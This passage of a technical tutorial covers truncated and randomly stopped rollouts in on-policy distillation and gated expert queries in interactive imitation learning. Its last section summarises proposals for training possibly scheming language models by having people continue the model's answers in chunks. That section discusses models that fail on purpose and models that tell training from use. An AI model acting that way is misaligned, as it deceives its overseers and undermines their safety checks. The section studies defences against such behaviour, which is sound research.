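|---|---|---|---|---|
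| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Qwen3 1.7B | 50.95 | 65.30 | 62.35 | 65.85 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B | 69.20 | 77.95 | 65.85 | 69.20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.5 35B | 73.80 | 83.85 | 5.40 | 75.15 |
| Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-3 4B | 13.45 | 66.60 | 22.95 | 27.20 |

Early stopping won every comparison here, but in the second row the student learnt nothing from it, and it won only because full rollouts made the student worse. In the third row, training on full rollouts destroyed the student's ability to solve problems. A scheme that changes the student less will look good against one that does this much damage. All four pairs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the first pair with all parameters trainable, full rollouts won by 58.2% to 56.2%. Early stopping won the same test with the Gemma pair by almost 13 points.

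Training is also more sensitive to the choice of r when the teacher is poorly matched to the student. When a Gemma student learnt from a Qwen teacher, training was stable with 50 tokens but not with 100.

Higher accuracy did not mean closer imitation. Before training, the first student's typical answer on MATH-500 was about 860 tokens long, and its teacher's was about 1,150. Full rollouts lengthened the student's answers to about 1,530 tokens, while early stopping shortened them to about 380. At the positions where student and teacher still differed most, the early-stopped student's preferred token matched the teacher's 41.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% after full rollouts. Accuracy alone would not reveal this difference, which matters if the goal is for the student to behave like the teacher and not only to answer correctly.

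Zhou and colleagues also tried training on 100 tokens chosen from anywhere in a full rollout. The 100 tokens with the largest divergence accounted for about 93% of the loss, yet training on them alone raised accuracy only from 50.95% to 53.35%. Choosing the tokens where the teacher was least certain gave 63.3%, still less than the first 100 tokens. The size of the divergence at a token is therefore a poor guide to how much the student can learn from it.

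### Stopping at random and reweighting

Stopping every answer at the same point leaves everything after that point unscored, however many answers the student writes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* by choosing the stopping point at random.

1. Divide the maximum length into equal blocks.
2. Before the student starts an answer, pick one block at random, with equal chances for all.
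3. Let the student write to the end of that block, or until the answer ends by itself.
4. Have the teacher score every token.
5. Divide each token's contribution to the update by the chance that the student was allowed to get that far.

With four blocks, the student always writes block 1 but reaches block 4 only a quarter of the time. Each token in block 4 therefore counts four times, to make up for the three in four answers that stopped earlier. In the last column of the table, each block would contribute 1 to the update, so a complete answer would contribute 4.

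| Block | Chance of being written | Weight | Total if the answer stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4/3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 8.33 |

The four totals average exactly 4, the same as with complete answers. On average, the student writes (1 + 3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4)/4 = 62.5% of the text. A fixed cut at 62.5% would save just as much, but it would give a total of 2.5 every time, so averaging over more answers would never bring the estimate up to 4. The estimate would be biased, as with the shortened expert drives in cost-based imitation.

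Reweighting replaces this bias with variance. The totals run from 1 to 8.33, and their variance is 0.48 times the square of the full contribution. For m blocks and answers that run to the maximum length, the figure is

1 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)/m.

The standard deviation is thus 69% of the full contribution for a single answer with four blocks. If the answers are alike, averaging over 256 of them reduces it to about 4%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues use blocks of 128 tokens and a maximum length of 16,384, so the longest answers have 128 blocks. For answers of that length, the standard deviation is 98% for one answer and about 6% for a batch of 256. Tokens in the last block have a weight of 128, and even if every answer would run to the full length, about one batch in seven would include no tokens from that block. Without blocks, the last token's weight would be 16,384.

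The scheme is less exact than the example. The ordinary loss is divided by the number of tokens in the batch, which is unknown when answers stop early, so the program uses an estimate from the previous batch. The weighting preserves the sum of the contributions on average, but the scale of that sum can be slightly off. The first 25 training steps use complete answers, because untrained students tend to write short ones and stopping early would save little.

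In the main tests, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learnt from a teacher with 4 billion. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Score, full | Score, random stops | Tokens saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30.1 | 29.4 | 34% | 1.8× |
| Code | 28.5 | 28.1 | 48% | 2.2× |
| Following instructions | 59.8 | 60.1 | 25% | 1.3× |

In mathematics and code, random stopping reduced training time by a larger proportion than the token count because it skips late tokens, which require the student to process a longer text. With a 30-billion-parameter student and a 235-billion-parameter teacher, random stopping made training 1.5 times as fast, and the mathematics score was 57.2, compared with 56.9 for full rollouts.

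The extra variance showed up in the training loss. With shortened rollouts and batches of 256, the loss at a typical step differed from the average of its neighbours by 7.5%, compared with 2.1% for full rollouts. Batches of 512 reduced the 7.5% to 6.0%. A team limited to small batches would therefore have noisier updates.

If random stopping is equally likely to end at any block, it saves at most about half of the tokens, and only when answers run to the maximum length. A fixed cut at 10% made training five to eight times as fast. Random stopping saves less but keeps the objective of full distillation, so if the teacher's feedback becomes misleading after a few thousand tokens, the student still learns from that feedback.

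### Finishing only some of the answers

A trainer can also let some answers run long and stop the rest early. In *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) choose which answers to continue based on how well the student and teacher agree at the beginning.

1. The student starts four answers to each problem and writes 128 tokens of each.
2. At every position, the program lists the 16 most probable next tokens for each model and counts how many are on both lists.
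3. It averages this overlap over the 128 tokens and keeps the best start for each problem.
4. It fills the remaining places with the best of the other starts from the whole batch.
5. The student continues the chosen answers to a limit of 5,000 tokens and trains on them. The program discards the others.

For the OpenMath student, dropping half of the starts raised the average on five competition tests from 59.4 to 64.2 and made training 1.6 times as fast. Dropping half at random gave only 58.35, so the gain came from which ones were dropped. Most other student-teacher pairs gained less. With the R1-Distill student and its improved teacher, dropping three quarters raised the score from 41.97 to 42.81 and made training 2.2 times as fast. One pair improved when the program dropped half of the starts but got worse when it dropped three quarters.

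The overlap needs to be measured over a reasonably large number of initial tokens. The R1-Distill student scored 38.8 when the overlap was measured over the first 32 tokens, 42.05 with 64 and 42.8 with 128.

This selection trains the student mainly on answers whose beginnings the teacher might have written and skips those where the two models differ most, a drawback that the tests don't measure. An engineer who worries about strange answers would want more labels on the skipped ones, as long as the teacher can still judge them.

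Zhao and colleagues also truncated every answer at the same length, using the R1-Distill student. The student scored 29.9 before training, 36.7 after training with a 1,000-token limit, and 42.0 with a 5,000-token limit, which matched full rollouts of up to 7,168 tokens. The 1,000-token limit therefore kept only 56% of the improvement. This is evidence against very short rollouts, and Zhang, Chai and colleagues found a loss at 1,536 tokens with the same kind of student and teacher. Zhou and colleagues' students needed far fewer tokens, perhaps because their answers were only about a tenth as long.

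### A longer rollout that moved the student further

Longer rollouts can change a student more without improving it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, and scores each of the student's tokens by how much more probable that training made it, rather than having the student copy a teacher's probabilities. A strong student can then benefit from what a weaker model learnt without copying its weaknesses.

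Feng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student for 40 steps with rollouts of about 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens. They measured the resulting students' token preferences along 64 fixed texts of about 16,000 tokens. All three students' preferences had moved towards those of the small model's improved version along the whole length, and the student trained with 6,000-token rollouts had moved furthest. But that student had the lowest accuracy, at 45.6% on two years of the competition, compared with 48.8% for the student trained with 2,000-token rollouts. Before training, the student had scored about 42.6%.

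Feng and colleagues suggest that late in a long answer, the text is unfamiliar to both versions of the small model, so the ratio between them is large but meaningless. They offer this only as a plausible explanation, and the comparison comes from one early checkpoint. Rollouts shorter than 2,000 tokens did not consistently do better, and they conclude that the best length depends on the models.

### Whether short rollouts are enough

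Truncation gives no guarantee for anything the student writes after token r. If the student disagrees with the teacher at rate ε on the first r tokens, the expected number of disagreements in a full answer is at most

rε + (H − r).

With r = 1,536, H = 15,360 and ε = 0.001, this limit is about 1.5 errors for the trained part and 13,824 for the rest, or one for every later token. The failure in the obstacle task is an example. A growing schedule trains on every position only if its cap reaches H, while random stopping trains on every position from the beginning.

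One of two proposed explanations for why truncation works as well as it does is that late feedback is so unreliable that the student loses nothing by missing it. Zhang, Chai and colleagues tested this by training on one tenth of each rollout at a time. Early and middle parts helped most, the benefit declined towards the end, and late parts could leave the student worse than before training. The theory for noisy teachers, where an early mistake can spoil all later feedback, also supports this explanation. But if late feedback did much harm in ordinary training, truncated rollouts should have clearly beaten full ones, whereas for the R1-Distill student the best truncated version was ahead by only 0.3 points.

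According to the other explanation, the student learns general habits from the teacher's early scores, such as how to set up a problem, and keeps to them later. Zhou and colleagues trained a student on the first 100 tokens and found that divergence at later positions also dropped by 30–40%. Zhang, Chai and colleagues had students continue from beginnings written by the teacher. This helped an untrained student a little but did not help a student trained on truncated rollouts, presumably because it already wrote such beginnings itself. When they made the weaker model the teacher, training on truncated rollouts lowered the stronger student's performance towards the teacher's, so bad habits carry over as well.

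The explanations lead to different choices of r. If late feedback is harmful, increasing r makes things worse, and a better-matched teacher would help more. If habits carry over, r must be large enough for every important habit to appear. For example, a teacher that checks its result at the end of each answer would never pass this habit on to a student that stops after 1,000 tokens.

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that long rollouts can hurt when student and teacher share few likely tokens, but that truncating them removes scores the student needs from the later stages of its reasoning. It proposes training on stored answers from the original student. These answers are complete but usually shorter than those a student writes during training, and the student has to write them only once. Training on them worked better than training on stored answers from the teacher.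 However, the stored answers do not change as the student does, so the method loses the guarantee that comes from labelling the student's current states.

Most of the evidence comes from students with fewer than 10 billion parameters learning mathematics, where the first steps often determine the method and the rest is calculation. Early stopping and random stopping have broader support, because each worked on three kinds of task and, in mathematics, with a student of at least 30 billion parameters. But Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared random stopping only with full rollouts, not with a fixed cut. Most of the students in the truncation experiments could reason step by step before training. Zhou and colleagues think full rollouts may well work better in much larger training runs, and they did not test long-horizon tasks. In agent tasks, the student's most serious trouble may begin only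 after dozens of turns, and a teacher may have to take over to show how to recover.

### Plotting disagreement by position

A bad choice of the rollout length r can go unnoticed during training because the training loss covers only the first r tokens. It shows up when the student writes complete answers and the teacher scores them.

1. Set aside a few hundred prompts, and have the student answer them in full, both before and after training.
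2. Have the teacher score every token, and compute the divergence between the two models at each position.
3. Average the divergence over stretches of about 100 tokens, and plot it against position with a line at r.
4. At several positions before and after r, have the teacher finish a sample of the answers, and record how often it succeeds.

Suppose r is 1,000 and the divergence was 0.30 at every position before training. If it is now 0.10 up to token 1,000 and 0.12 afterwards, what the student learnt has carried over to later tokens. If it jumps to 0.28 just after token 1,000, the student has learnt to imitate only the part it was trained on, and r is too short. A gradual rise is harder to interpret, because it can occur without any truncation. Zhang, Chai and colleagues found that divergence rose with position on complete answers, while Zhou and colleagues found it highest near the beginning.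 The curve from before training, or from a student trained on full rollouts, is therefore a better comparison than a flat line.

When divergence is high late in the rollout, the engineer can use the teacher's completions from those positions to decide what to do. If the teacher still solves most problems from there, its scores are probably useful, and the engineer can raise the cap or switch to random stops. If it does no better than the student, longer rollouts would mostly add noise, and a teacher closer to the student or lower weights on late tokens would be more promising.

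Only long answers reach the late positions, and long answers often come from harder problems or failed attempts. Training can also change answer length, as early stopping did, so the two curves may describe different problems at the same position. Scoring both versions of the student on the same fixed set of long texts, as Feng and colleagues did, removes this effect. But the student didn't write those texts, so the engineer needs both plots.

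The check takes little compute compared with training. A run of 530 steps, with 64 problems per step and four answers per problem, produces about 136,000 answers. Another 500 complete answers add less than 0.4% to that number, or about 4% to the number of tokens if the training answers were a tenth as long.

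## Asking the expert only when it is needed

A fixed rollout length stops the learner after the same number of steps whether or not it needs the expert. A *gate* is a rule that sets, during the run, when control or a query passes to the expert. The learner rollout length r then varies, and might be 5 steps before a difficult bend and 500 on a straight road. If the expert takes over, a second rule sets when the learner gets control back, and therefore the query chunk length k. A person makes these decisions in a *human-gated* system, and software makes them in a *robot-gated* system.

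### A person who watches

With DAgger, a human driver may have to turn a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this makes the labels worse, because people need to feel the car respond in order to steer well. Executing the driver's actions at random steps may be no better, since the driver experiences it as a lag in the controls and may overcorrect.

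In HG-DAgger, the learner drives until a human expert judges that the car is in an unsafe state. The expert then takes the wheel, steers back to a safe stretch of road, and returns control by pressing a button. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries become labels.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. They cloned a first policy from 10,000 labels, then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. These counts are too small to show which of the two interactive methods is better, but HG-DAgger learnt faster and more steadily in simulation.

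The person has to watch every step closely, including the many where nothing happens. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly.

Their experiment also produced a possible threshold for an automatic gate. The learner was an *ensemble*, a set of neural networks trained for the same task, and its *doubt* was how much their proposed actions varied. Kelly and colleagues recorded the doubt each time the person took over and averaged the last quarter of these values. The final policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states with doubt below this average, and 7.5 when it started in states above it. They used the threshold only to assess the policy. As a gate it would often act too late, because about half of the takeovers it averages probably happened at lower doubt.

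### A classifier that calls for help

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed, does not need a person to watch.

1. Have the expert label some states, and mark a state as unsafe if the squared difference between the learner's steering and the expert's exceeds a threshold τ.
2. Train a classifier to predict this mark from the camera image alone.
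3. Let the learner drive where the classifier predicts safety, and the expert drive elsewhere.
4. Add only the states that the classifier flagged to the training data, and retrain both the policy and the classifier.

Zhang and Cho report that their method made fewer queries than DAgger in a car-racing simulator and completed more laps without a crash. A human supervisor could do other work between requests, but each request would disrupt that work. Their expert was a program, so the experiment doesn't measure this disruption.

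Because of step 4, the expert never labels a state that the classifier wrongly marks as safe, so retraining corrects neither the policy nor the classifier there. Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's guarantee if τ rises gradually. But the classifier flags fewer states as τ rises, and once it flags none, the expert no longer supplies the labels that the guarantee depends on.

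### ThriftyDAgger's two tests

A difference in actions is also a poor measure of danger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a robot gripper can safely deviate from the expert's path in open space, whereas a small deviation can ruin a grasp. Their gate therefore uses two other measures and calls the expert if either is high.

*Novelty* is the variance of the actions that an ensemble of policies outputs, averaged over the action's components. The engineer trains each policy on a different random sample of the expert's data, so the policies' actions tend to differ in states unlike any in that data.

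*Risk* covers familiar states where the robot still tends to fail, such as the moment it must fit a ring over a peg. A separate network estimates Q, the discounted chance that the robot reaches its goal from the current state, and the risk is 1 − Q. Training this network requires a signal that shows when the task is complete. Because of the discount, high risk can also mean the goal is far away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63.

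The engineer sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing a budget α_h, the share of steps at which the robot should ask for help. Each threshold is then the value that a share α_h of the robot's earlier states exceeded. With α_h = 0.01 and 10,000 recorded states, about 100 states lie above each threshold. Since either test can trigger a request, the total can approach twice the budget. In Hoque and colleagues' simulation with a 1% budget, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

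The robot gets control back under stricter conditions. Its risk must fall below the median for its earlier states, and its proposed action must be close to the expert's. Suppose the expert takes over when the risk exceeds 0.9 and returns control when the risk falls below 0.5. If the risk then hovers between 0.89 and 0.91, the expert keeps control. With a single threshold of 0.9, control would switch back and forth. Lowering the return threshold makes interventions longer, so it influences k without fixing it in advance.

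### What the supervisor pays

Hoque and colleagues first tested the gate on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The learner started from 30 demonstrations, and each interactive method then ran for 10,000 steps. The table shows how much help the learner received per successful training episode and how well the final policies succeeded. The length of an intervention is the ratio of the two averages before it in the table.

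| Method | Interventions | Expert actions | Actions per intervention | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 5 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 9 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 14 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 50 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.8 | 35 | 44 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
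| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |

ThriftyDAgger gave the best policy, but with a 1% budget the person still controlled 42% of the steps. The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, not how long the person then stays in control. The extra expert actions may explain some of the gain over HG-DAgger, but they can't explain all of it, because ThriftyDAgger without its novelty test also used more expert actions than HG-DAgger and did no better.

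Whether ThriftyDAgger or HG-DAgger takes less supervisor effort depends on how hard it is to watch the robot. Suppose that watching one step takes w times as much effort as supplying one action, and that each interruption takes as much as 10 actions. ThriftyDAgger, with 44 supplied actions and 0.9 interruptions per episode, then takes 44 + 0.9 × 10, or about 53 units of effort. With HG-DAgger, the person supplies 20 actions and watches 97 robot steps, which takes 20 + 97w units if taking over needs no further preparation. The two are equal when w is about one third. If w is lower, HG-DAgger takes less effort for a single robot.

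Robot gating compares better with human gating when one person supervises several robots. In a user study, 10 people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps under each method. They played a card-matching game between requests when using the robot-gated methods, but couldn't play with HG-DAgger because they had to watch all three robots.

| Method | Interventions | Expert actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
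|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. When a physical robot had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

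These results date from 2021, and later work has questioned gates based on uncertainty. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) finds that in simulated driving, uncertainty estimates don't match when people intervene. It also argues that a preset threshold cannot adapt as the policy changes. Its method instead trains the gate to imitate human interventions. This requires examples of interventions, so a person probably still has to watch some early runs. The gate may also fail to call the expert in dangerous situations that this person misses.

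### A radius around the labelled states

An ensemble's members can disagree because they lack data or because the expert has two good ways to act. More labels resolve only the first kind of disagreement. CRSAIL, a method published in December 2025 in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, avoids confusing the two by measuring novelty from the states alone.

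1. Clone a first policy from demonstrations.
2. Run this policy without asking for labels. For each state it reaches, compute the distance to the fifth-nearest state that has an expert label.
3. Choose a share α, and set a radius R so that about that share of the distances exceeds R.
4. Run the current policy for a complete episode, then ask the expert to label every state whose distance exceeds R.
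5. Retrain, and repeat from step 4 with the same R.

With 999 calibration states and α = 0.2, R is the 800th smallest distance, so 199 of the states lie outside it. Setting a threshold from ranked scores like this is called *conformal prediction*. If a new state is *exchangeable* with the calibration states, meaning that any ordering of them all is equally likely, the chance that it triggers a query is at most 20%. This limits the expected query rate whatever the shape of the distribution.

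The assumption does not hold during training, because each retrained policy visits different states, successive states in an episode resemble each other, and every new label shortens some of the distances. The main experiments used an α of 0.93 or 0.95, which should have meant querying almost every state, but the actual query counts were far lower.

| Simulated task | Queries in the whole run, as a share of DAgger's | Queries until expert-level reward, as a share of DAgger's |
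|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3% | 11% |
| Pushing an object | 28% | 45% |
| Hopping on one leg | 37% | 63% |

The last column averages the published means over five sizes of starting dataset. It shows smaller savings because DAgger kept labelling every state after reaching the expert's level. An engineer who would have stopped DAgger at that point should expect savings closer to those in this column.

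CRSAIL used 65% fewer queries than ThriftyDAgger on the pendulum task but 33% more on the hopping task. The expert often fell in the hopping task, so its demonstrations included failing states, and distance from the demonstrations was a weaker sign that the learner was in trouble.

Recalculating R for each new policy would keep the query rate close to α even after the learner had stopped needing the expert, so the paper keeps R fixed. A larger α still leads to more queries, but the total can't be predicted from α, so a team with a limited budget also needs a hard cap on labels. A low α can make training less reliable. On the pushing task, only 60–80% of runs reached expert level at α = 0.5, while all did at 0.91 and above.

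Because the expert labels the states after the episode, the expert can answer many queries in one sitting. CRSAIL therefore reduces labelling effort, but it doesn't protect the robot, because nobody takes over during the run.

### Putting a price on expert control

If the task has a reward, training can weigh the benefit of the expert's help against a penalty for using it. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with random assignment instead of a gate that responds to the state. It divides each episode into blocks of k steps and gives the expert control of each block with probability λ, which training adjusts.

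1. Compare the return from the expert's blocks with the return from the learner's.
2. Subtract a price from the expert's advantage, proportional to how much block results normally vary.
3. Raise λ if the remainder is positive, and lower it if it is negative.
4. Train the learner by reinforcement learning on its own blocks, and by imitation on the expert's.

Without a penalty for using the expert, λ would stop falling once the learner matched the expert. When the penalty was removed, the expert kept some control to the end in 13 of 25 continuous-control tasks. A penalty ten times the default removed the expert after an average of 0.6 million steps, often before the learner had benefited from its help. At the default penalty, the method needed fewer than half as many steps as ordinary reinforcement learning to reach a good score on the typical continuous-control task.

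The result of a single action depends mostly on what happens next, so one-step blocks show little about who acts better. Longer blocks make the difference clearer, but there are fewer of them, so the best block size is a compromise. If d(k) is the expert's average advantage in blocks of k steps, divided by the random variation between blocks, the precision from N steps is d(k)√(N/k). Suppose d is 0.02 at 10 steps, 0.2 at 100 and 0.3 at 1,000. With N = 100,000, the precision is 2, 6.3 and 3, so blocks of 100 steps are the best of the three. Affinita and colleagues found that lengths of about 75 to 300 steps worked best, and used 100. The purpose of k here is to make the comparison reliable, whereas the fixed chunk lengths discussed earlier spread the overhead of a query over more labels.

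λ also responds to the quality of the expert. In a task where a cart had to swing up and balance a pole, λ reached zero after 9.8 million steps with an accurate planner as the expert, but after 2.2 million with a planner that assumed masses 90% too low. Affinita and colleagues suggest that λ could later help to budget queries to expensive experts. Their experiments measure simulator steps, so they don't show how much expert time this would save.

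### When a few queries are enough

The rules so far are heuristics, but *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* analyses a rule with a proof. Suppose the expert gives noisy answers, choosing each action with some probability, and the learner wants to take the most probable one. The *margin* is the difference between the two highest probabilities. An expert who brakes with probability 0.7 and steers with probability 0.2 has a margin of 0.5.

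The algorithm, RAVIOLI, considers every model in its class that is consistent with the labels so far. It queries the expert if these models could disagree about the best action in the current state. Otherwise, no query is needed, because with high probability one of them is the expert's true model.

Let M be the number of training steps at which the expert's own policy would face a margin of ε or less. For linear models with d features and T episodes of H steps, the number of queries is then at most of order

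HM + H²d² log T/ε²,

leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. With H = 10, d = 5, ε = 0.5 and no small margins, the formula gives 10,000 log T. After 1,000 episodes this is about 69,000, more than the 10,000 steps taken, so the bound promises no saving. After a million episodes it is about 138,000, or 1.4% of the steps. If 1% of the expert's steps had small margins, HM would add up to a million queries, another 10% of the steps.

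The margin condition applies only to states that the expert's policy would visit without noise. This matters in driving, where a person may be sure what to do on an ordinary road but unsure in a skid. In outline, the argument is that the learner can leave the expert's path only from a state on it. If the margin there is large, the learner's model must have a substantial error, so RAVIOLI queries the state and learns from the answer. Such errors can happen only a limited number of times, and each leads to at most H bad steps. Applying selective querying directly to DAgger would require large margins in every state the learner visits.

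For more flexible models, one factor of d becomes the *eluder dimension*. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of states in which a learner that has fitted all the earlier states can still be wrong about the next one. If a task consists of 1,000 unrelated exceptions, the label for one does not help predict the others, so the learner may need about 1,000 queries. A lower bound in the paper shows that some dependence of this kind is necessary in the worst case.

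On CartPole, a simple balancing task, the method performed as well as one that queried the expert at every step, and it used far fewer labels. For large neural networks, nobody can check every model that fits the data, so an ensemble is a rough substitute. Its five members may agree in a state where a sixth, equally good model would disagree. The guarantee also assumes realizability, meaning that the model class contains the expert's model. If it doesn't, all the remaining models can agree on the wrong action.

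### A gate that misses 5% of dangerous states

Suppose a lap has 1,000 steps, 20 of them in dangerous states, and the gate flags 95% of the dangerous states and 1% of the safe ones. On average, it asks the expert for about 29 labels per lap, of which 19 are for dangerous states and about 10 are false alarms. That is 97% fewer labels than if the expert labelled every state.

The gate also misses one dangerous state per lap on average. If misses are independent, 64% of laps contain at least one miss. If the learner makes a serious mistake in 10% of the states the gate misses, about one lap in ten includes such a mistake.

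More training helps only if the gate misses different dangers on different laps. If it misses a random 5% each time and the same dangers come up on every lap, 0.25% of them remain unlabelled after two laps and about 0.01% after three. If it always misses the same 5%, perhaps because the camera can't detect ice, those dangers stay unlabelled however long training continues.

To find these states, an engineer can have the expert label a random 1% of the states the gate passed over. This requires about 10 labels per lap but finds a missed danger only once every 100 laps on average. A 10% sample finds one every 10 laps but needs about 97 labels per lap, more than three times as many as the gate requests.

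A strict budget can make the gate miss dangerous states even when it ranks states perfectly. If the expert labels one state per request, a budget of 1% allows 10 labels per lap, so at least half of the 20 dangerous states go unlabelled. Longer interventions help if the dangerous states come close together.

### Signs that a gate is failing

Fewer interventions may reduce costs, but Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. A falling query rate may mean that the learner has improved or that the gate is missing the learner's mistakes. Crashes without a preceding request suggest the second explanation, as do wrong actions in the random sample. Another sign is a policy that does little better with help available than without. In the peg task, LazyDAgger's policy succeeded in 55% of trials with help and 48% without. When Hoque and colleagues removed ThriftyDAgger's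 novelty test, the final policy averaged only 0.3 requests for help per successful episode and failed in 8 of 20 trials. Lowering the threshold helps if the missed states score just below it. If they score far below, the gate needs different inputs or labels from states where it did not request help.

When control switches rapidly between the learner and the supervisor, as with SafeDAgger, there are many interventions of only a few actions each. This tires the supervisor and can be dangerous, because two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when control alternates between them, as Kelly and colleagues note. Using separate thresholds for taking over and handing back control reduces rapid switching, and so does setting a minimum intervention length.

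Labels can also concentrate in a few states. The engineer can check by measuring the distance from each new label to the nearest earlier one, or by counting labels per stretch of road. If most requests come from one bend and the learner still fails there, the engineer can repeat the earlier check for slips and have the expert label some of those states twice. If the repeated labels conflict, the ensemble may keep disagreeing no matter how many labels it receives. If they agree, the learner may lack a sensor or the capacity to represent the right action. In either case, limiting queries per region would free the expert's time for other parts of the task.

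## Imitating trusted people when rare failures matter

Accuracy, reward and falls per lap are all averages, which can hide rare failures. If a model writes a billion answers and ruins one in 100,000, its success rate drops by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but 10,000 answers are ruined. Most of the bounds so far have a similar weakness because they assume that the cost of a single step is at most 1. A learner that rarely disagrees with the expert can still be dangerous if one disagreement can kill someone. In such cases an engineer may care less about the quality of the typical action than about whether the learner ever does something that a trusted person would not.

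### Having people continue the model's answers

*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a 2024 Alignment Forum write-up of ideas by Ryan Greenblatt, applies imitation to this problem. Its "schemers" are language models that may fail on purpose. Their work is hard to check when people can't recognise every harmful answer. Imitation avoids part of this difficulty because the people who write the training examples only have to avoid writing harmful answers themselves.

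The simplest case is a task with a one-word answer, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. People answer a random 1% of a billion tasks, and the model trains on those answers and does the rest. Because the training tasks are a random sample, training should quickly correct any frequent failure. By the post's estimate, there would be at most a few deliberate failures among the 10 million training tasks, which puts the failure rate at around 1 in 10 million.

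Long answers are harder because each word the model writes changes the text it has to continue. Forward training would deal with this by training a separate model for each word position, but that is impractical for long texts. The post therefore proposes the following procedure.

1. People answer 0.5% of the tasks in full, and the model trains on their answers.
2. The model writes a complete answer to a new task.
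3. The engineer cuts this answer into chunks of k words.
4. For every prefix (no chunks, the first chunk, the first two, and so on), a person writes the next k words.
5. The model trains on the people's words. The process repeats from step 2 until people have worked on 1% of the tasks.
6. The model answers the remaining 99% alone.

Suppose the model writes a 2,000-word report and k is 200. One of the ten prefixes ends after 800 words and might contain a wrong figure. A person then writes their own version of words 801 to 1,000, perhaps correcting the figure. The model's version of those words appears in later prefixes, but the model is never trained to imitate it.

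The method has limits even if it works as intended. The post assumes that the model can't cause a catastrophe in only a few actions, and it does not claim that the method eliminates rare failures. Imitation may also produce a less capable model than reinforcement learning does.

### Choosing k with a classifier

During training, the model sees a prefix of its own text followed by up to k words from a person, whereas in use it has written all the text itself. If the model can tell training from use, the assurance weakens, because its behaviour in training is then poorer evidence of its behaviour in use. The post therefore suggests training a classifier to distinguish human text from model text, and making k small enough that the classifier is never very confident. The engineer knows who wrote each chunk, so labelling the classifier's data correctly requires no extra work.

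A classifier's low accuracy doesn't show that training covers every kind of text. A classifier that is always right about 2% of the chunks and guesses at random on the rest is right only 51% of the time, even though it detects a kind of text that training doesn't cover.

Limiting the classifier's confidence helps more, according to a short calculation that is not in the post. Suppose an ideal classifier sees equal amounts of both kinds of text and never puts the probability of model authorship above 90%. Then no text can be more than nine times as common in use as in training, so the model's mistakes can be at most nine times as frequent in use as on the training text. In general, if the odds never exceed c to 1, the expected number of mistakes in an answer is at most cHε, where ε is the error rate on the people's chunks. The earlier bound for chunks had k in place of c, so with 200-word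 chunks a factor of 200 becomes a factor of 9. This assumes that the final model wrote the prefixes. A real classifier may also miss differences that a better one would find, so its highest odds may understate c.

Longer chunks give the classifier more evidence. If each word multiplied the odds by 1.01, they would reach about 1.6 to 1 after 50 words, 7 to 1 after 200 and 21,000 to 1 after 1,000.

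The post suggests chunks of around 200 words for models like those of 2024 but larger, sampled at a temperature of 1, though it reports no measurements to support this figure. At lower temperatures the model's text differs more obviously from a person's, so chunks may have to be much shorter. People can make longer chunks possible by writing more like the model, but only where they are confident that the difference is harmless. A commenter suggested that another model could rewrite both the human and model text to remove quirks that reveal which is which.

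### What the chunks cost

The post estimates that writing all the chunks for a task costs less than ten times as much as writing one full answer. To write the next k words well, a person may have to work out the whole answer and keep only its beginning. If they complete the answer at every prefix, they write H words the first time, H − k the second, and so on down to k. The total is

H(H/k + 1)/2 words,

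or (H/k + 1)/2 times the length of one answer. The table gives the results for a 2,000-word answer.

| Chunk length k | Prefixes | Words written | Multiple of one answer | Words of prefix to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 6,000 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 11,000 | 5.5 | 9,000 |
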